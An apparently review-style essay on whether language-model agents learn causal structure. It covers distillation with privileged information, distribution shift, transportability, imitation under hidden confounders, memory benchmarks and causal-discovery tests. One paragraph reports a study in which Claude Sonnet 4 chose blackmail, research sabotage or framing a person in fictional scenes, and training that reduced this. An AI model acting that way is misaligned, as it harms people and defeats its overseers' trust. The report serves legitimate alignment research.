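The smallest model's advantage could be due to chance. The figures in the last column come from students answering without a separate thinking phase. When students had a thinking phase, the differences were small and mixed. But the teacher's large gain from the solutions clearly did not pass to the students.

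This may be because a solution to one problem isn't available on the next. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) cites a study in which self-distillation worked when the private information was a rule shared by all inputs and failed when it was specific to one input. By the same logic, an agent could learn from engineers that nobody should restart the payment server at noon, since that rule can be stored in its weights, but it couldn't learn what a colleague said on the phone about today's update.

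Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, draw a similar rule from robotics, that a teacher's private information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives and harmful if the student has to assume or memorise it. In one driving project, the teacher saw an exact map of the scene and the student saw only a camera image, but the training worked because the image contained what the student needed. For language models that reason at length, they report losses of up to 17% after training with privileged information.

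According to *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), a student without its teacher's private information can never fully match the teacher, and trying to do so pushes it to learn spurious correlations between the task and that information. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), for example, students that saw only a test question wrote phrases such as "the given solution", although nobody had given them one. But *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that agents learned effectively despite this gap, from teachers that saw only the actions of stronger agents.

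Informed teachers can also discourage the steps that would reveal the missing fact. Robert and Qader describe evidence that a teacher with the solution gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which mark the points where a student would reconsider. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) warns that suppressing expressions of uncertainty may lead to overconfident wrong answers. Human episodes could easily have the same effect. An engineer who has just been told by phone what is wrong has no reason to read the error log, so the episode goes straight from alert to rollback. An agent that imitates it learns to skip the log, even if the log contains what the engineer was told.

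A direct test would train two agents on episodes in which people used a fact they knew, with the fact included in one agent's training record and left out of the other's, then compare how the agents perform when neither is told the fact. The experiments with informed teachers don't settle this, because the students in them learn from their own attempts instead of from finished human episodes.

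## Why the errors surface when conditions change

An agent can rely on the wrong cue without harm as long as that cue accompanies the right one. The web service needs a restart after an overload and an engineer after database corruption. Suppose 95% of evening outages come from overloads and 95% of daytime outages come from database corruption. A model that restarts the service in the evening and calls an engineer during the day is right 95% of the time. A model that reads the error log, but misreads it one time in ten, is right only 90% of the time.

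Then the company gains customers on another continent, and half the outages at every hour are overloads. The first model is now right half the time, while the second is still right 90% of the time. The hour had predicted the type of fault only because of when customers were online. It never determined what the service needed, so the correlation disappeared when customers' hours changed, even though the servers stayed the same.

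### The incident log with more severe cases

The log of restarts and rollbacks also becomes misleading when conditions change. Suppose the share of severe incidents rises from 50% to 80%, perhaps because a new tool automatically clears up most of the mild ones. Restarts still fix 90% of mild incidents and 20% of severe ones, and rollbacks still fix 96% and 60%. Restarting every time would now fix $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 34\%$ of incidents, and rolling back every time $0.2 \times 0.96 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 67.2\%$.

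The old log still shows an 83% success rate for restarts. That figure was already 28 points higher than restarting everywhere would achieve, and it is now 49 points higher. The loss from choosing restarts has also grown, from 23 points to 33.

Collecting new episodes would not correct the ranking. If the original agent keeps choosing actions the same way, it will restart in 260 of the next 1,000 incidents, and restarting will fix 178 of those, or 68.5%. Rolling back will fix 61% of the incidents where the agent tries it, so restarting will still look better, even in a log recorded entirely under the new conditions.

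### Four kinds of change

Conditions other than the mix of cases can also change. The table shows the effects of four separate changes to the original example, in which half the incidents are severe. The middle column gives the success rates that would appear in a new log, and the last column gives the share of incidents that each action would fix if the agent used it every time.

| What changes | New log: restart / rollback | Used every time: restart / rollback |
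| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 83% / 63.6% | 55% / 78% |
| Mix of cases: 80% of incidents are severe | 68.5% / 61% | 34% / 67.2% |
| Assignment: the agent restarts in 10% of mild and 90% of severe incidents | 27% / 92.4% | 55% / 78% |
| Effect: rollbacks fix only 10% of severe incidents | 83% / 18.6% | 55% / 53% |
| Interface: the old commands no longer work | 0% / 0% | 55% / 78% with the new commands |

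When the assignment changes, the recorded success rate for restarts drops from 83% to 27%, although restarts work as well as before. Someone comparing the two logs might look for a fault in the restart script. This kind of change happens whenever a new agent takes over from the one that wrote the log.

A software update might change the effect of rolling back by making severe faults hard to reverse. Restarting in every incident then becomes slightly better than rolling back in every incident. An agent that can see severity does best by rolling back in mild incidents and restarting in severe ones, which fixes 58% of incidents.

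An interface change alters what the agent must type but doesn't affect the servers. Everything the agent learned about restarts and rollbacks is still true, but copying an old episode word for word produces an error message.

### Which causal knowledge carries over

In *External Validity* (2014), Pearl and Bareinboim work out when someone can apply a known causal effect in a new setting without repeating the experiment there. They call this *transportability*. Their first example is a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New York's population is older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the overall effect in New York is

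$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z),$$

where $z$ is age and the star marks quantities for New York. The first factor comes from the trial. The second requires only a count of how many New Yorkers are in each age group. With severity in place of age, the same formula gives the 34% and 67.2% above.

Pearl and Bareinboim add points labelled $S$ to the causal graph to show where two settings might differ. An arrow from $S$ to a variable means that whatever determines that variable might differ between the settings. Leaving out the arrow assumes that it does not. The effect is transportable if one can rewrite it so that $S$ appears only in terms without a $do$, because one can estimate those terms by observing the new setting without intervening in it.

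This test sorts the changes in the table:

- If the mix of cases differs, $S$ points to severity. Once severity is fixed, $S$ no longer matters to the result, so $P(y \mid do(a), s) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(a), z)\,P(z \mid s)$. The effect carries over after reweighting.
- If the assignment differs, $S$ points to the action. Setting the action from outside removes the arrows into it, including this one, so the effect carries over unchanged.
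- If the effect differs, $S$ points to the result, and no reweighting can remove it. Someone has to learn the new effect from the new setting.

An interface change fits this scheme if the graph has separate nodes for a command and the action it triggers. The change alters the link between them but not the links from the action onwards.

The logged rates of 83% and 63.6% don't apply in any of these cases, because they depend on the old agent's habits and the old mix of incidents. If the log omits severity, the rates can't be reweighted to match the new conditions.

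Even a recorded variable can mislead if it is only a proxy for the one that matters. In a second example, Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skills, which affect neither treatment nor outcome but vary with age. The trial's results need reweighting if New Yorkers score differently because they are older, but apply unchanged if New Yorkers are the same age and learn languages earlier. The data on treatment, skills and outcomes can look identical in both cases.

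Incident alerts could pose the same problem. Suppose only severe incidents used to carry the word "critical", and now 80% of alerts carry it. If the incidents have become worse, restarting everywhere would fix 34% of them. But the monitoring team may have lowered the threshold for using the word, with half the incidents still severe. Restarting everywhere would then still fix 55%. Three in eight alerts marked "critical" would be for mild incidents, so restarts would fix 46% of the incidents marked "critical" instead of 20%. A search that matches alerts by their wording would retrieve severe old incidents for these mild new ones.

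When conditions change, one step between an action and its outcome can sometimes stay the same while another changes. Suppose restarts help only by lowering the error rate, which they do 90% of the time. Services recover in 90% of cases when the error rate falls and 20% when it stays high. The recovery rate after a restart is then 83%, as in the earlier version of the example in which the agent tossed a coin. If restarts on new hardware lower the error rate only half the time, but recovery depends on the error rate as before, the recovery rate becomes $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 55\%$. An operator can estimate this from the error rates after a few restarts, without waiting to see which services recover.

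A causal model should therefore need fewer corrections after a change, because only the altered part is out of date. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) tests this for pairs of variables in which one causes the other. When the change affects the cause, the model with the correct causal direction adapts many times faster.

The benefit of a correct causal graph is less clear when models learn from demonstrations. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models that use the correct graph to predict an environment's behavior with models that don't. The graph helped most when the joint state of the environment changed, and made no difference when the agents' behavior changed. When the models could observe everything, a model without the graph predicted new conditions as well as one with it.

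### The theorem of Richens and Everitt

Transportability shows how causal knowledge helps an agent adapt. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent needs this knowledge if it has to cope with enough different changes. It can't rely on a substitute, such as some other regularity that a neural network picks up.

They measure performance by *regret*, the gap between the average score of the best possible rule and that of the agent's rule:

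$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U].$$

If an agent has zero regret under every change in a large set, its choices determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the score. If its regret is at most a small positive amount $\delta$, its choices determine an approximate causal model, in which the error in each probability grows in proportion to $\delta$ and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret rules.

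The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The changes are interventions that fix a variable, or relabel its values by a rule that ignores the other variables. The agent must do well under all of these, for every variable in the environment, and under every random mixture of them.
- The best choice depends on the state of the environment, so no single rule is best under all conditions.
- The agent's decision affects the score but not the environment. This covers classifying an image but not restarting a server.
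- The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions need finely tuned numbers, such as a variable that alters how widely scores vary but never their average.

The proof shows how an investigator could infer the causal model from the agent's choices. Richens and Everitt illustrate this with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. An invented numerical example works the same way. Each morning, an agent puts either a database engineer or a network engineer on call, and it scores 1 if the day's fault is in that engineer's area. Let $X$ be whether a backup ran overnight and $Y$ whether the fault is in the database. The agent sees neither. The investigator knows the scoring rule, can tell the agent about any intervention, and wants to know whether backups cause database faults.

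1. The investigator tells the agent that someone has forced a backup to run. The agent picks the database engineer, so the probability of a database fault, $p = P(Y = 1 \mid do(X = 1))$, must be above one half.
2. The investigator now describes a mixture. With probability $q$, someone forces a backup. Otherwise, someone makes sure that the fault is in the network. The overall chance of a database fault is $qp$.
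3. The investigator lowers $q$ until the agent switches to the network engineer, which an optimal agent does at $qp = 0.5$. If it switches at $q = 0.625$, then $p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8$.
4. The investigator repeats the procedure with the backup prevented. If this gives a probability of 0.3, backups cause database faults. If it gives 0.8 again, they do not, however strongly the two correlate on ordinary days.

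Once the investigator knows how backups affect faults, they can use similar mixtures to find how often backups run, then what causes them to run, and so on. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes this as working backwards from the score by induction.

In this example, an agent with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between $q = 0.594$ and $q = 0.656$, so the investigator could only place $p$ between about 0.76 and 0.84. If preventing the backup changed $p$ only slightly, the investigator might miss the causal link.

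### What the theorem does not show

An agent that does well under its training conditions, or under a handful of changes to them, need not have a complete causal model. Richens and Everitt expect such an agent to have learned some causal knowledge, but their theorem requires robustness to the full set of changes. Nobody could test a language-model agent on all of those changes, so the theorem can't be used to show that an agent that has passed a benchmark has a complete causal model.

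The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a causal model. If two causal graphs fit the training data equally well but call for different actions after a change, no learner can be sure of doing well under both. In that case, the theorem implies that the agent won't be robust, which is the more relevant reading for an agent that learns only from the server log.

Here, "learned" means only that the agent's choices across all the changes contain the same information as a causal model. The agent might produce those choices with an explicit graph or with a network whose weights nobody can interpret, and it might not be able to answer questions about causes.

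In the basic version, someone also tells the agent what has changed. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received a certain treatment. The doctor knows this and has to work out what the treatment implies for diseases, side effects and symptoms, without experimenting on the patients. An agent that must first notice the change has a harder task, so it needs at least as much causal knowledge.

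Detecting a change may not reveal what changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) gives the example of a fair coin that starts landing on one side three-quarters of the time. Two different changes can produce exactly this result, so data from before and after can't distinguish them. The paper's planning method therefore keeps probabilities for both the possible changes and the possible current situations, and updates them after every observation.

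If an agent responds to every incident with a restart and its success rate drops from 55% to 34%, the cause could be that 80% of incidents are now severe. It could also be that the mix of mild and severe incidents is unchanged but restarts now fix only 48% of the mild ones.

Assuming that decisions do not affect the environment would exclude most language-model agents. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) drop this assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* and extend the result to tasks with several steps and partial information.

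Some changes still fall outside the theory because they are not naturally interventions on existing variables. Richens and Everitt mention adding new variables and selecting which cases to include. A new tool might add variables, and a memory that starts deleting failed episodes is selecting cases.

### When the hidden context shifts

Changes in the mix of cases are especially harmful to a learner imitating an expert if the records omit something the expert knew. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) study this problem in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, for a learner that can see the missing fact when it acts. The learner still has to work out how the expert used that fact, because the old episodes don't contain it.

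Suppose incidents are either mild or severe, and an expert always restarts in one kind and always rolls back in the other. The log contains 80% restarts and 20% rollbacks, but no severities or outcomes. A new agent sees the severity of each incident it handles. If it knows that 80% of the expert's incidents were mild, it can infer that the expert restarted in the mild ones. But if the mix may have changed since then, the expert could equally have faced 80% severe incidents and restarted in those. Both explanations fit the log perfectly, but they lead to opposite actions in every new incident.

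Tennenholtz and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the context does not affect how the situation develops after each action, that there are at least as many contexts as actions, and that the mix of contexts may have shifted by an unknown amount. Under these assumptions, there are always two expert policies that could have produced the same records, even though each could be the best policy under one scoring rule and the worst under another. Without further information, the records are useless for imitation, and an agent that copies them could end up with the worst policy.

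Even without a shift, several policies may fit the records. In the example, a log with equal numbers of restarts and rollbacks from an equal mix of incidents would not show which action went with which severity. Tennenholtz and colleagues use the term *ambiguity set* for the policies that fit the records. They suggest choosing one of these policies at random at the start of each episode, which on average does at least as well as the worst of them.

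The problem disappears if the context affects only how the situation develops and not how good each outcome is. In that case, an agent that reaches the same situations and takes the same actions as often as the expert performs as well as the expert. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that every policy in the ambiguity set is then optimal, as long as every context the agent will meet also occurred in the expert's data. Many real tasks fall in between. For instance, if severe incidents produce many further error messages, the old episodes contain clues to how severe each incident was.

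Feedback also helps, because an agent that can see how well its own actions work can use the expert's records as a guide and correct for the unknown change. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that one such method, which resamples the recorded episodes to fit the new mix, converges to an optimal policy.

### Successful episodes with outdated commands

Experiments with language-model agents have mostly changed the interface or the type of task. None of the experiments described below varies only the mix of cases, so they don't directly test the prediction from the server log.

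Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, gave agents successful past episodes from ALFWorld, a household simulation. The episodes used an earlier command format, but the agents had to use the current one. For each of 134 tasks, a search retrieved ten of the 252 stored episodes. The table gives success rates in percent for two versions of the Qwen2.5 model.

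| Retrieved text | 14 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.4 | 87.3 |
| Old episodes, unchanged | 20.1 | 69.4 |
| Old episodes, cut to about 2,000 tokens | 23.1 | 80.6 |
| Old episodes, outdated commands rewritten | 82.1 | 88.1 |
| MATE | 81.3 | 93.3 |

With the episodes, the smaller model's success rate fell from 72.4% to 20.1%. Rewriting 19 of the 877 lines raised it to 82.1%, higher than without the episodes. Cutting the text by almost nine-tenths recovered only three points, so excess length was not the main problem. Length mattered more for the larger model, which gained 11 points from the cut.

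Li and colleagues used these findings to develop a program called MATE. It removes old instructions, rewrites outdated commands using a fixed list, and keeps each action with what came before and after it. Without the rewriting step, the smaller model's success rate with MATE fell to 51.5%.

Stale action formats caused this failure, not confounding. The old episodes showed the right household actions but phrased them in an outdated format. In a separate test with freshly collected episodes, the same retrieval method raised the smaller model's success rate from 72.4% to 79.9%. New command names would not have repaired the old episodes if they had misrepresented what the actions achieve.

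The results show how heavily a model can rely on retrieved text. The prompt also contained the current instructions and an example of how to complete a task, and the model could solve most of the tasks without help. A newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, also did worse with the old episodes, and its success rate fell from 78.4% to 59.7%. It failed 38 tasks that it had solved without them and solved 13 that it had failed.

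### From easy tasks to hard ones

Ferraz and colleagues tested fine-tuned versions of Ministral 3-8B and three other models, and all four did much worse on task types missing from their training. On ALFWorld, they solved 62% to 99% of new tasks of familiar types, but only 2% to 34% of tasks of unfamiliar types.

The benchmark's usual test would not have revealed this, because its held-out tasks belong to the same types as the training tasks. On that test, a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B scored 94.1%, better than the scripted expert's 89.6%. When Ferraz and colleagues held out whole task types, the same model solved 21.3% of the tasks from those types.

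Retrieving more episodes did not make up for a lack of hard-task episodes in the store. With four retrieved episodes instead of two, Ministral 3-8B solved 65% of the hard ALFWorld tasks if the store included episodes of hard tasks, but 7% if it contained only easy ones. Searching the store again at every step didn't reliably help either. With two episodes retrieved from the easy-only store, it lowered success on the hard tasks from about 11% to 7%.

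The simulator was the same for easy and hard tasks, so the change was in the mix of cases. It was an extreme change because the hard types never appeared in training. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about whether the models had relied on non-causal cues. A model that had learned to clean objects using only causal cues might still not know how to heat them. However, Ferraz and colleagues note that the hard ALFWorld tasks often combine steps that also occur in the easy ones, so a model that understood those steps should have had an advantage.

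### Two benchmarks called MemTrapBench

Two unrelated groups published benchmarks named MemTrapBench in 2026. Both test how models respond to memories that don't suit the current task, but one uses web browsing and the other conversation.

In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) built 231 browser tasks with a median length of 15 steps. Each task has a goal and a plausible wrong route. The agent gets either no memory or a short note of advice that stays in its prompt throughout the task. Helpful notes point to the right route, conflicting notes point to the wrong one, and control notes concern a different task. The table gives success rates in percent.

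| Model | No note | Helpful note | Conflicting note | Note for another task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8 | 36.3 | 1.3 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1 | 42.0 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5 | 53.2 | 1.3 | 23.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 32.9 | 62.3 | 6.9 | 31.2 |

Notes for other tasks had little effect, so the damage comes from what the conflicting notes recommend, not from the extra text in the prompt. Chen and colleagues emphasize that stronger models lose more, up to 26 points, but these models also start with higher success rates. As a share of its original success rate, the strongest model loses the least, at 79%, while the others lose between 88% and 94%.

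In a related test on 77 WebArena tasks, five models took the first step of the wrong advice 63% to 72% of the time, and the rate had no clear link to a model's ability. When a conflicting note diverted agents using the two Qwen models, they returned to their original course in only 7% to 15% of cases. Chen and colleagues chose these tasks for their sensitivity to memory, so the effects are probably smaller on typical tasks. On the 231 browser tasks, warning Qwen3.5-27B to verify the advice before following it reduced the harm from conflicting notes by 17 points, but also reduced the benefit of helpful notes by 11 points.

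The conflicting notes were wrong from the start, so the benchmark doesn't involve a change in conditions. It measures what happens once an agent has advice that no longer applies, however the agent got it.

*MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a change. Most of its 1,050 test items begin with a conversation in which one approach is correct and end with a related question that calls for a different one. In one item, the user asks for ways to make 24 from sets of four numbers. Ordinary arithmetic works for the earlier sets, but the last set, 4, 1, 1 and 1, requires a factorial ($4! = 24$). Gemini-3-Flash missed this answer after seeing the earlier examples, though it found it without them.

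Other items test whether the model keeps applying a formatting rule after the task it was meant for has ended, or believes a false safety claim from earlier in the conversation. Wang and colleagues tested two models with the full conversation and with four memory systems. Another language model judged the answers for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 85.2% without memory and between 54.7% and 71.2% with it. Qwen3-30B averaged 81.8% without memory and between 62.9% and 71.0% with it.

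Every final question could be answered without memory, so memory could do little to improve the answers but could make them much worse. The scores don't measure how often memory does harm in normal use, but a control shows that the misleading content is responsible for the harm here. On items where the task changes partway through, Gemini-3-Flash scored 92.3% without memory, 94.4% with a harmless conversation in memory and 31.1% with the misleading one.

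One group of items is similar to the server example because the record includes the reason for an exception. A model recommends epinephrine for a child with a severe allergic reaction. The user insults the model and says this child has a rare condition that makes the drug fatal. The final question is about a different, otherwise healthy child who needs epinephrine, and the model declines to recommend it. When Wang and colleagues removed the insults from these items but kept the medical facts, the correctness score rose from 66.4% to 91.1%. The model could usually tell that the exception applied only to the first patient, so most of these errors occurred because it reacted to the insults, not because it misunderstood why the drug had been wrong.

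## What passive learners can still learn about causes

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that copes with enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Their theorem does not show whether an agent could learn one from records alone. Judea Pearl has argued that it could not.

### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts causal questions into a hierarchy, which the server log can illustrate:

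- *Association* is about what tends to accompany what. In the log, 83% of restarts ended in a fix.
- *Intervention* is about what would happen if someone set the action. Restarting in every incident would fix 55%.
- *Counterfactuals* are about what would have happened otherwise. If a restart failed in a severe incident, would a rollback have worked instead?

Answers at one level generally don't settle questions at the next. Two companies with identical logs could need opposite actions, and even perfect experiments can't answer some counterfactual questions. Restarts fix 20% of severe incidents and rollbacks fix 60%, so a restart fails in 80 of every 100. If rollbacks work wherever restarts do, they would have fixed 40 of those 80. If the two remedies never work on the same incident, rollbacks would have fixed 60. A rollback would therefore have fixed between 50% and 75% of the incidents where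 a restart failed, and more coin-toss trials of the same kind would not narrow that range.

In a passage that Lampinen and colleagues quote, Pearl concludes that systems based on statistics cannot reason about "actions, experiments and explanations". He thinks a cleverer training objective would not help, because a system that only optimizes some property of its data, without reference to the world outside the data, stays at the level of association. His argument seems to rule out causal knowledge in a language model trained only to predict text.

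### Learning from other people's experiments

Lampinen and colleagues reply that passive data can be experimental rather than observational. Suppose an engineer tosses a coin in each of the next 1,000 incidents to choose between restarting and rolling back, then publishes the success rates. Anyone who reads the report learns how often each action works without having to try either one. Language models are trained on many such reports, including scientific papers and accounts of people debugging software.

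This is compatible with Pearl's formal result, which concerns data without interventions. But reading reports only gives a model facts about systems that somebody has already tested. The more ambitious claim is that a passive learner can learn a strategy for testing new systems and use it once it can act.

Suppose a demonstrator faces a system with variables $X_0, \ldots, X_n$. It sets each one in turn, watches what happens to the others, and then uses the results to reach a goal:

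$$do(X_0 = x_0),\ \ldots,\ do(X_n = x_n),\ do(X_i = x^*).$$

The experiments follow the same sequence in every episode, so a learner can copy them on a system it knows nothing about. The results reveal the system's causal structure. The demonstrator chooses its final action from these results, without private knowledge that is missing from the record, so the learner has the same information. The fixed sequence also protects the learner from self-delusion, because it can't mistake its own choice of experiment for evidence about the system when that choice never varies.

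### A causal link that never appeared in training

To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained a small transformer to imitate an expert on simulated systems of five variables, A to E. Every episode had a new causal graph. The expert set each variable once, was then told to make one of them as large as possible, and chose the best intervention.

In the training graphs, D never affected E, even indirectly, although a common cause could make the two correlate. In the test graphs, D was the strongest influence on E. An agent that had only memorized which variables affect which would not have used D to raise E. The trained agent did use D, and it earned close to the maximum reward.

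Simple shortcuts can also earn some reward in this task, so the researchers compared the agent's choices with four of them. One repeats whichever experiment gave the target its highest value, another picks the intervention that moved the target most, and the other two rely on correlations. The agent's choices were much closer to the expert's strategy than to any shortcut. The network also had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so its design did not force it to treat D like the rest. Follow-up tests confirmed that the agent had to intervene at test time rather than only observe.

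In a version with ten variables, only five mattered in each episode, and a cue marked which ones. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations it had never seen in training.

### Explanations that settle confounded data

A second set of tasks used images of objects that differ in color, shape and texture. In each episode, one of these features determines the reward, and the agent isn't told which. If the feature is shape, for example, the agent must pick up the object with a unique shape. The agent first gets three trials with a "magic wand" that can change an object's features. The agent might make one object the only square, pick it up, and see whether it gets a reward. In the final trial it has no wand, and each object is unique in a different feature.

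Imitators learned to experiment here too, and succeeded with new combinations of features. During training they also had to predict short explanations, such as "correct, the latent feature is shape, and this object is uniquely square". Without the explanations, they learned and generalized less readily.

Lampinen and colleagues then removed the experiments and made the training data perfectly confounded. The rewarded object was now unique in color, shape and texture, so no amount of data could show which feature mattered. When the unique features later belonged to different objects, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape still chose the uniquely shaped object, while those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture.

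The explanations supplied information that the actions and rewards did not contain. Similarly, an imitator could learn which cue to follow from a note reading "restarted because the log showed an overload", even if every overload in its training data happened in the evening. But the agents followed whichever feature the explanation named, and they could not have corrected a wrong explanation from the data. If an engineer's notes reflected a mistaken theory of restarts, an imitator would learn that theory just as effectively.

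The last experiment used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The researchers described the wand task in words and put four example episodes in the prompt. In the examples, the deciding feature was always one of two, say color or shape, and in the test episode it was the third. When the examples included explanations and written reasoning, the model could work out the new feature and choose correctly. Without them, it had some success on the two familiar features but failed to generalize to the third. The researchers had chosen example episodes that worked well on the familiar features, so an arbitrary prompt might do worse.

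### When the argument applies

The argument applies only if the demonstrations include experiments. The server log has none, because the agent restarted the server to fix it, not to find out what restarting does. The learner must also be free to experiment once it acts, but few companies would let an agent try every remedy in turn on a live payment system. The simulated systems were small and provided as many training episodes as the learner could use. They also either showed all their variables or had one simple hidden rule.

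Lampinen and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming passive learning is as good as active learning, or that confounding is no problem for passive learners. They expect models that also practise by acting to develop more robust strategies. Most current agents have practised this way through reinforcement learning, so when one experiments well, it is hard to tell how much of that skill it learned from reading.

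### Reasons in the training data

Explanations can also affect what a much larger model learns from examples of good behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenes where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar scenes in which the assistant did nothing wrong, but the rate of misbehavior only fell to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but now it more often explained why. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and a training set almost three times as large lowered it to about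 1%.

Training on near-copies of the test scenes improved the test score but did not reduce misbehavior on a separate automated audit. A quite different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, improved the test score equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on it also did better on the audit.

One interpretation is that near-copies leave the reason for good behavior ambiguous, as the confounded objects did. A model could fit them by learning to behave well in scenes of that particular kind. But Kutasov and colleagues did not test which cue the model had learned, and the advice data differed from the near-copies in several ways besides containing reasons. The drop from 15% to 3% is better evidence that reasons help, because the scenes and the outcome stayed much the same. Even there, the extra instructions may have improved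 the responses in other ways. The researchers say they cannot fully explain why their methods work.

### A theorem about fine-tuning

Some researchers think ordinary training cannot produce reliable causal judgement at all. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, offer a proof. They consider two answers to a causal question that look almost the same to the model, such as descriptions of two large graphs that differ in one arrow. If the model scores an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, the two scores can differ by at most

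$$B\kappa\sqrt{2\delta},$$

where $B$ limits the size of the weights, $\kappa$ limits the size of the features, and $\delta$ measures how different the two answers look. With $B = 10$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0002$, the scores can differ by no more than 0.2. In larger graphs, a single arrow is a smaller part of the description, so $\delta$ shrinks and the answers become harder to separate.

The bound holds for "lazy" training, which barely changes the model's internal features. Training that builds new features can escape it, so the theorem doesn't support the paper's broader claim that the failure is intrinsic to fine-tuning. One of the paper's examples also illustrates Pearl's limit rather than a limit created by lazy training. It compares the chain $V_1 \rightarrow V_2 \rightarrow V_3$ with the fork $V_1 \leftarrow V_2 \rightarrow V_3$, which imply exactly the same independences,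 so nobody could tell them apart from a list of correlations, however they had been trained.

In Roy and Parbhoo's alternative, a language model proposes several candidate graphs. A separate program then prompts the model with small questions, such as whether one variable would change if someone changed another, and uses the answers to update the probability of each graph. If the assumed error rate is one answer in ten and two graphs imply different answers to a question, the model's answer multiplies the odds in favor of the graph that matches it by nine.

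They tested this on Corr2Cause, a benchmark in which a model is given correlations and independences among variables and has to decide whether a causal claim must follow. GLM-5.1 scored 34.2 out of 100 when asked directly and 93.2 with the program. A much smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the benchmark scored 92.0.

But the model answered the questions about hypothetical interventions from the same list of correlations, so it gained no new evidence about any real system. The improvement shows that breaking a hard question into small ones helps, but this does not overcome the limits of observational data. The paper's harder test, with up to 24 variables, can't show much about causal discovery either, because the correct answer was "no" in all 18,000 cases. A program that always said "no" would have got a perfect score.

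### Seeing an effect where there is none

An agent that runs a good experiment still has to interpret the result. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this, using a task that psychologists use on people. The model reads a list showing whether each of 20 to 100 patients took a medicine and whether they recovered. The recovery rate is the same with or without the medicine, for example 40%. The model then rates the medicine's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The researchers count 0 as the correct answer and any higher rating as an *illusion of causality*.

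Across 1,000 such lists, GPT-4o-Mini gave an average rating of 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33. Gemini answered 0 in about 20% of cases, Claude in 5%, and GPT-4o-Mini in none. Invented medicines got ratings at least as high as real ones, so knowledge about drugs such as paracetamol doesn't explain the result.

A rating of 0 is a strict standard for the shorter lists, because if four of ten patients recover in each group, the true difference could still be around 40 points in either direction. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that models may avoid the ends of a scale. A more serious problem is that every list showed no effect, so we can't tell whether the models misread the evidence or would have given similar ratings to any list. All three models date from 2024 and were not told to reason step by step, so the results may not hold for current models.

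### Drones that came back

Several recent benchmarks let agents run their own experiments. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to design a drone by dividing protection among seven parts, such as the engine, wings and antenna. An agent could send out 200 drones in up to ten batches. It learned how many survived, but saw damage only on the survivors. It then submitted a final design and a report explaining the choice. The researchers tested the design on 1,000 drones.

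The benchmark has 14 scenarios based on two traps. In one, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone, and bad weather can destroy the antenna. Drones with broken antennas therefore survive more often, and most of the survivors come back with antenna damage. An agent that responds to this damage by strengthening the antenna makes its drones easier to find. Survival is a collider here, like success in a memory that keeps only successful episodes. In the other trap, hidden electromagnetic interference affects both the altitude at which drones fly and whether they fail, so altitude seems to affect failure more than it does.

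The researchers tested 30 models:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 at several reasoning settings, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-OSS-120B
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.5
- Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite
- xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and 4.20
- four versions of DeepSeek, three each of GLM and MiniMax, two each of Kimi and MiMo, and Hy3-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max

The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, achieved 68.0% survival. The best possible designs achieve 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario, and random designs achieve 52%. An earlier ranking on CausalGame's website has DeepSeek V4 Pro first with 70.9%, so the order at the top probably means little.

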